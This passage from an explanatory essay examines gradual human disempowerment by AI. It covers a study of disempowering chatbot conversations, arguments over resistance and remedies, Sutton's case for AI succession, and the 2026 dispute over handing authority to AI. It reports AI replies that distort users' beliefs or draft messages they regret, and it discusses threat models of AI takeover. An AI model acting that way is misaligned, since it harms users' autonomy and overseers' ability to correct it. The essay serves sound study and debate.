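- *Value judgment distortion* means that the user leaves moral judgments to the AI, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- *Action distortion* means that the user leaves important personal decisions or actions to the AI, for example by sending a lover messages that it wrote.

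Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those on software development.

Besides rating the potential for harm, the researchers looked for signs that users had actually adopted a false belief or acted against their values. They found the first in 0.048% of conversations and the second in 0.018%. Some users regretted sending messages that the AI had drafted, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because most people who regret something do not go back and tell the chatbot. The ratings are also imprecise. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the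 time, but the scale has only four levels, so a moderate case rated as severe still counts as agreement.

The researchers studied the trend in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe potential became more common, especially after May 2025. A shift towards riskier topics cannot explain all of the increase, because the rate also rose within those topics. But the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

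Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment higher than average, so a company that trained its models only to please users might make the problem worse. But when the researchers tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers in training, picking the answers it scored highest did not make disempowering replies much more or less common.

None of this measures people's influence over a society. People could think clearly and act on their own values under a government that ignored them, while a country where millions let AI write their love letters could still vote out its leaders. The study does suggest one way that relying on AI might weaken people's influence over society. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, and the people in those teams mostly approve what the AI produces, important work could stop reflecting human values before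 AI replaces anyone.

### Whether people would resist

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a related danger in which smaller harms build up until a shock causes a collapse. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) summarises her scenario as a "perfect storm" of manipulation, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance, declining trust, economic disruption and rights violations, each of which weakens society's ability to cope with the others. Her scenario ends in visible breakdown, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think the economy and government might keep working impressively without serving people.

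Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that both scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. In them, losing a job makes a worker poorer and less politically influential, which makes the next job easier to automate. But losing a job can also make a worker join a union or vote for a party that promises to restrict AI. He thinks scenarios that leave out such conflicts, which social scientists have studied for more than a century, treat people as onlookers.

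His historical examples are the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He sees early signs of a similar movement against AI in hunger strikes, attempts to poison AI training data, and the Hollywood writers' strike. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. Other people would defend AI because their jobs or companionship depended on it, so the main conflict might be between two groups of people.

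He also doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it, because political systems differ so much. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over companies. But the Party can also use AI to restrain its citizens.

Like Brown and Duguid, Jedlička thinks that a forecast can turn out wrong because it frightens people into acting. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point when the expectation of very advanced AI changes society enough to redirect AI's development, perhaps before any such AI exists. But fear could also make rivals build faster, and Jedlička does not predict which reaction would be stronger. He accepts that disempowerment might proceed for years much as the gradual scenarios describe before unrest interrupted it, and that a failed uprising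 could strengthen those in power.

### What makes resistance work

Some of the scenarios include resistance. Christiano expects popular campaigns for reform, but thinks they will be poorly directed and that countries that slow down will fall behind. In one version of Critch's story, people ask their governments to shut down the automated firms, but a government could do this only by fighting a civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to let governments stop protests before they spread. Jedlička is right, though, that the scenarios give little detail about how the conflict would unfold.

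Their best answer to him is that resistance needs leverage. The Luddites were angry and organised, but few of them could vote. The government sent about 12,000 troops and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The Swing rioters also lost at first, and courts sent hundreds to Australia. But Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) found that places near the riots were more likely to elect supporters of political reform in 1831, and Parliament extended the vote the following year. The riots helped because voters and politicians feared a revolution, but a government with automated police might not fear one.

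Strikes would lose force in a similar way. If a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's work, a strike by half of all workers costs it 40% of its revenue. If it gets only 8% from those taxes, the same strike costs it 4%.

This suggests that resistance would be strongest partway through the process. As a rough illustration, suppose that resistance equals the share of influence people have lost (their reason to act) multiplied by the share they still have (their means of acting). When they have lost 20%, the result is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. It peaks at 0.25 when they have lost half, and falls to 0.09 when they have lost 90%. On this model, Jedlička's objection is strong for the early and middle stages, and Kulveit and colleagues are right about the last one. People would reach the last stage only if they failed to act in time, perhaps because rising incomes kept them from noticing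 the loss.

Local communities, like workers, have leverage over AI companies, because they can often refuse the land, electricity and building permits these companies need. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion of American data-centre projects that opponents had helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. Most of these were delays, and a company can build elsewhere, so communities can bargain over AI but cannot stop it on their own.

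### Proposed remedies

Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They propose work of four kinds.

"Gradual Disempowerment" calls for better measurements, such as how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and how complex laws have become, so that people can act while they still have influence.

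They would also limit AI's influence by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems can own and taxing the revenue they generate. They expect these limits to be stopgaps, because the more a rule reduces profits, the harder companies will try to get round it, and the economies of countries without the rule may grow faster. A third group of proposals would strengthen people's influence directly, through faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI output that people can understand, and AI delegates that represent their users' interests. A delegate could help someone negotiate with an automated company, but the user would still need to be able to tell whether it was negotiating well. The fourth is basic research into how a society of people and machines could keep serving its human members, which they call "ecosystem alignment".

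Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on each token that an AI model processes for a final customer. At a 10% rate, the government would collect 10 cents on each $1 of usage. The tax would go to the country where people use the model, so countries without AI companies would benefit too. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass it soon, while states still need their citizens. The tax could replace lost revenue, but it would also make the state depend more on AI and less on its people, much as dependence on oil revenue made oil states unresponsive.

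Governments could reduce that risk by giving citizens shares in AI companies instead of payments that a minister can cut. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's warning that owning capital may not preserve power when technology changes quickly, as England's landed aristocrats found when industrialists overtook them. But the aristocrats lost their power slowly. They kept their property, and through the House of Lords they could still veto most laws until 1911, well over a century after the Industrial Revolution began. Citizens would also need formal power, in the form of voting rights that the companies could not easily dilute.

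## From 2023: whether machines that decide better should be given authority

Giving citizens shares and votes in AI companies makes sense only if people ought to keep their influence, and some people who work on AI now doubt this. In *AI*, Parekh (2026) summarises a distinction that the essayist Scott Alexander drew in October 2026. *Successionists* think AI should rule the Earth after humans, even at the expense of human interests. *Handoverists* put human interests first, but think machines that share human values might serve them best by being in control. Almost everyone in AI safety opposes successionism, but Alexander finds handoverism plausible.

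### Sutton's case for succession

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, helped to found reinforcement learning and won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 2025. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", he said people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity and should not resist it. The same year he argued at a University of Toronto event that giving advanced AI agents autonomy may be desirable and even necessary, according to Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*. He explained his reasoning in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

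1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity, and people disagree about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that AI, or people augmented by AI, will inevitably succeed present-day humanity. He is less sure of the date. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he once put the chance of something like AGI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040.

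The first step is true, but rivals without a common government still agreed to stop making the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Recent progress makes the second and third steps more plausible than they were in 2023. The fourth is the weakest because superior intelligence does not by itself give control, which is also the problem with Turing's prediction. A much larger gap in intelligence might change that, but Sutton's four steps do not show how.

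All four steps are also predictions, and Sutton draws advice from them. Sutton's abstract for another talk, *The future of AI*, calls AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and says people should therefore embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". This does not follow, because the inevitability of an event is not a reason to welcome it. Few people, for example, want to die sooner because death is inevitable. Like Moravec, who called robots humanity's children, Sutton needs a separate argument that the successors would be worth having.

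Sutton offers a partial argument by comparing the politics of AI to the politics of people. In both, he thinks, people should avoid centralised control based on fear and seek decentralised cooperation. If AI systems turn out to have interests of their own, this is a serious point, because people have often used fear as an excuse for denying others their freedom. But it would justify freedom for AI systems, not authority over people, just as people who escaped slavery were entitled to equal citizenship but not to power over everyone else. Cooperation also requires the stronger side to have a reason to cooperate, and under Sutton's fourth step, the most intelligent beings have less reason to do so as their power grows.

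Some people who reject successionism also expect humanity in its present form to disappear. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) points out that many in Silicon Valley want posthumans to take over, as long as they are transformed versions of themselves.

### The argument from lives saved

The case for giving machines control is narrower and harder to dismiss. In the Axios report *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, Mills (2026) describes the argument that if AI proves better than people at curing diseases or averting disasters, refusing to give it control is unreasonable and perhaps even wrong. Supporters usually point to driverless cars. About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024. If driverless cars would halve that number, each year of delay would lead to more than 19,000 avoidable deaths, and enjoying driving is a poor reason to accept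 them.

Plato made a version of this argument in the *Republic*, where sailors who know nothing about navigation fight over the helm of a ship. He thought democracies chose their leaders just as badly. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave a more careful version in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). In his view, a person normally has legitimate authority over others if those others would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying that person's instructions than by relying on their own judgment. A driving system that crashes less often than human drivers seems to meet this condition.

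However, Raz added the condition that reaching the right answer must matter more than deciding for oneself. Most people would agree that it does when a driver has to brake, but not when someone is choosing whom to marry. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether government is more like braking or more like choosing a spouse.

### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies began to quarrel publicly over the subject in late 2026. In October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard that he adapted into an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). He said the AI industry had largely accepted that AI would take increasing control of companies and governing bodies. He added that people did not agree that this was good but shared "the intuition that it is inevitable", according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus”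 That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

Ball rejects the consensus. His main evidence is that if someone had described today's AI to its adherents five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment and disempowerment than there has been. This is a fair point about speed, but he is guessing what they would have predicted, and a slow start doesn't rule out a later handover. He also conceded that if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human competitors, "many foundational tenets of liberalism" may have to go, so his optimism depends on how that competition turns out.

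Ball had earlier argued that questions about where "we" want technology to go are misplaced, because no single mind governs the world. "History does not unfold by show of hands," he wrote, in a passage the Alexander Hamilton Institute quotes. This is almost the same as the first step in Sutton's argument. Ball does not think it leaves people without a say, but his argument makes inevitability harder to defeat simply by rejecting it.

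Other executives soon defended human control. On November 22 Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that if curing cancer meant losing "all agency and control and voice in the future", it was "a terrible sales pitch", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports.

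Neither man named Anthropic, but Axios did three days after Wang's post. Citing people familiar with internal discussions, Mills reported that some Anthropic employees agree that people will eventually cede authority safely to superintelligent systems, and that this would often be the right choice. She also quoted an old company slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

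Such training is relevant to one danger, that a machine will resist being overruled by people. It cannot stop people from giving up authority voluntarily or losing the skills they need to exercise that authority. The statement describes Anthropic's aim, not how reliably the company achieves it.

Amodei answered the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that no gain in efficiency or security was worth the loss of "legitimacy or self-determination". He distinguished AI that completes a task from AI that governs society, and called the latter "a terrible idea", according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. Castro (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Altman had used the same words about a gradual handover earlier that month.

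Amodei said he had mixed views on automating tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. More automation would often be desirable and save many lives, he said, but companies might need to slow or stop it where it threatened jobs or let AI develop more powerful AI by itself. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeated slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, sided with Amodei on this.

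Most of the earlier remarks that journalists cited against Amodei fit his distinction. In a February 2026 interview with the *New York Times*, he favoured turning decisions over to AI where lives depend on them, but he has also said that people will want to stay in charge of many decisions even if AI would make them better. In 2024 he predicted that in laboratories, where a professor now directs graduate students, AI systems would be "the leaders" and would order humans around. Quoted without that context, the prediction sounds like a forecast about government.

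An essay Amodei wrote in 2024 is harder to reconcile with this position. In it, he suggested, as one possibility, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans", based on judgments derived from human values. Deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. According to The Straits Times, Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

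Outside observers disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds it consistent with Amodei's public record. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer that Amodei supports handover from his writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, expects a "handoff", according to Parekh, but Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who joined the company in 2024, has disavowed the idea.

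Nobody has properly measured how common the view is. The writer Ruxandra Teslo estimates that some version of it is held by 30% to 40% of the AI safety community outside the AI companies, and by a larger share of people in core roles inside them. Her estimate is an impression, formed when she had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks. The executives have commercial reasons for what they say. Anthropic had gone public six days before Amodei's post, and Ball and Altman work for its main competitor.

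Mowshowitz's complaint applies to all the companies. He argues that most AI leaders know handover is unwanted but have no better plan. In his view, every alternative is at least as bad except not building superintelligent AI.

### Better by whose measure

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund calls the move from "knows better" to "should be in charge" the expert/boss fallacy. He replies to the would-be expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even if one adviser does know best, others need a reason to accept that adviser's rule, and a reason that only the adviser's supporters accept is not enough.

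The fallacy is easy to miss with driverless cars because nearly everyone agrees that better driving means fewer deaths. In many public decisions, people disagree about what counts as better. In the late 2000s, the organisation that allocates donated kidneys in the United States considered ranking patients largely by how many extra years of life a transplant would give them. This would have produced more years of life in total, but critics objected that it was unfair to older patients. The rules that took effect in 2014 match only the best fifth of kidneys to the patients likely to live longest. Even if software could estimate those extra years more accurately than any doctor, the two sides would still disagree about how much weight to give them.

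Alexander answers that a sufficiently good AI would understand human values as well as facts. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes him as preferring, out of five possible arrangements, one in which people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, and ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit". She doubts that anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent.

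Her doubt is justified, because people would have to judge the AI before handing over authority and could not correct a mistake afterward. Training can teach a model to win approval without making it better at its task. Even a fully successful test would show only how a system behaved while people still had power over it, and the handover would remove that power.

### Authority that people can take back

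A driverless car saves lives because of how it drives, not because people can't stop it. The argument that machines decide better is therefore a good argument for delegating decisions to them. To justify handing over authority permanently, its supporters would need to show that people gain something from being unable to take it back.

If people can withdraw an AI system, a frightened public might abandon a good one after one terrible accident, or a dictator might seize control of it. But being able to withdraw a system can also save lives. Suppose that a health system run by AI has a 95% chance of saving 10,000 lives a year for 20 years, and a 5% chance of having a hidden flaw that kills 50,000 people a year. If people can never withdraw it, the expected gain is 0.95 × 200,000 − 0.05 × 1,000,000 = 140,000 lives. If they would notice the flaw and withdraw the system after one year, the expected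 gain is 0.95 × 200,000 − 0.05 × 50,000 = 187,500 lives.

People might also withdraw a good system by mistake, and doing so halfway through would lose 100,000 of the lives it would have saved. If the chance of that mistake is q, the expected gain from delegation falls to 187,500 − 95,000q, and handover is better only if q is above 50%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that a handoverist has to argue that the risk of people mistakenly withdrawing a good machine is greater than the risk from a flawed one.

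Governments have milder ways to guard against panic. Many let independent central banks set interest rates, so that ministers cannot cut them before an election. Parliaments can still change the laws that created these banks, but that takes time and a public debate. A similar delay could stop people from removing a good AI system over a week of bad headlines, while still leaving them able to remove it.

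### What self-government is worth

People might lose something by never using their own judgment, even if a machine always decided better and they could always remove it. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill thought it a serious mistake to say that a good despot would be the best form of government. He argued that people who had no part in deciding their common affairs would become passive and stop developing their minds and their concern for others. In a related comparison, Amodei wrote that the efficiency of autocracy would not justify giving up self-determination.

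Medicine already separates knowledge from authority. A surgeon may know that an operation would save a patient's life, but a competent adult can refuse it. That right is strongest when the patient bears the consequences. A drunk driver has no similar right to drive, because other people may die. So the value of deciding for oneself is a good argument against letting an AI choose someone's career or religion, but a weak one against a car that automatically avoids pedestrians.

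Government falls between the two, since a bad law harms people who voted against it. If letting AI run a country's hospitals could halve deaths from disease, insisting on elected managers would sacrifice lives to express self-respect. But voters could choose that system themselves and keep the power to replace it. A permanent handover would bind future generations without their consent, and Teslo asks how even most people alive today would give theirs.

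Self-government also has practical benefits that comparing single decisions leaves out. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press had suffered a major famine, because governments that face elections and criticism have strong reasons to prevent one. Officials in a democracy may be no cleverer than those in a dictatorship, but voters can remove them. People could not put that pressure on a machine they couldn't remove, so they would have to rely entirely on it to act in their interests.

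### When separate tasks add up

Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task works well for developing a cancer drug. It is less clear for software that allocates housing, sets bail or drafts regulations, since governing consists largely of tasks like these. Mowshowitz thinks AI will obviously make some decisions, and notes that his coding software was making some as he wrote. Enough such tasks could amount to a handover of authority, even if nobody would call his coding software's decisions one.

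For example, suppose that a city runs 100 services with AI and keeps enough trained staff to run any five by hand. Before delegating each service, the council confirms that it could take that service back. Then someone finds a serious fault in the model that runs all 100. The city can take back five services but has to put up with the fault in the other 95, so the council has handed over control without ever voting to do so. It could have avoided this by asking how many services it could take back at the same time, or by using 20 unrelated models for five services each.

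AI development itself may be the most important case. According to Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, Claude made over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and each new version directly accelerates work on the next. Amodei accepts that it would probably not be safe to let Claude build successive leading models entirely by itself, but has not said where the limit should be. If Claude did the tasks of writing code, running tests and summarising the results, the staff who approved a new model would depend on its predecessor for almost everything they knew about it.

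According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, wants companies to report to governments how much of this process they have automated. The proposal is sensible because it would measure the total amount of automation, which approving one task at a time would not do.

### Whether the belief fulfils itself

Teslo's essay begins with an employee of a large AI company who told her that an AI would end up ruling humanity and that he hoped it would be kind. He did not want this outcome, but thought "we cannot stop at this point".

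People who build AI know more about it than most, so their expectations deserve some weight. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who thought the machines could be avoided mostly went to work elsewhere. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon", quoted by Mowshowitz, wrote that betting on the future of machines had for decades been the best predictor of an organisation's success. If so, the companies that grew were the ones whose leaders expected AI to advance. Those leaders were right about AI's progress, but that does not show that they are right about who will govern.

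The belief can also change what people do. Alexander has defended a plan in which careful companies build dangerous AI as fast as they can, then use their lead to make it safer before careless rivals catch up. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that this amounts to openly seeking dominance, since in both cases "we are the good guys" and must hurry. His objection has force because any company can consider itself careful. If three companies all follow the plan, they all accelerate, and perhaps none gains the lead it needed to make its AI safer.

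Governments may stop preparing to stay in control for a similar reason. Suppose that keeping enough staff to manage without AI costs £1 billion, and prevents a loss of £20 billion if a handover is still avoidable. The staff are worth paying for if the chance of avoiding it exceeds 5%. Officials who put the chance at 1% would let the staff go, making a handover more likely, and if it then happened, their estimate would seem to have been right.

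Talk of inevitability can also have the opposite effect. Within about five weeks of Ball's lecture, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and the head of AI at Meta had publicly rejected a handover. Such statements are easy to make, as Amodei said of his rivals', but they give employees, voters and courts something to hold the companies to.

Teslo has also said that some people building AI want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop by themselves. They think one company's restraint would inevitably achieve nothing, but a law that bound every company would remove their reason for thinking so.
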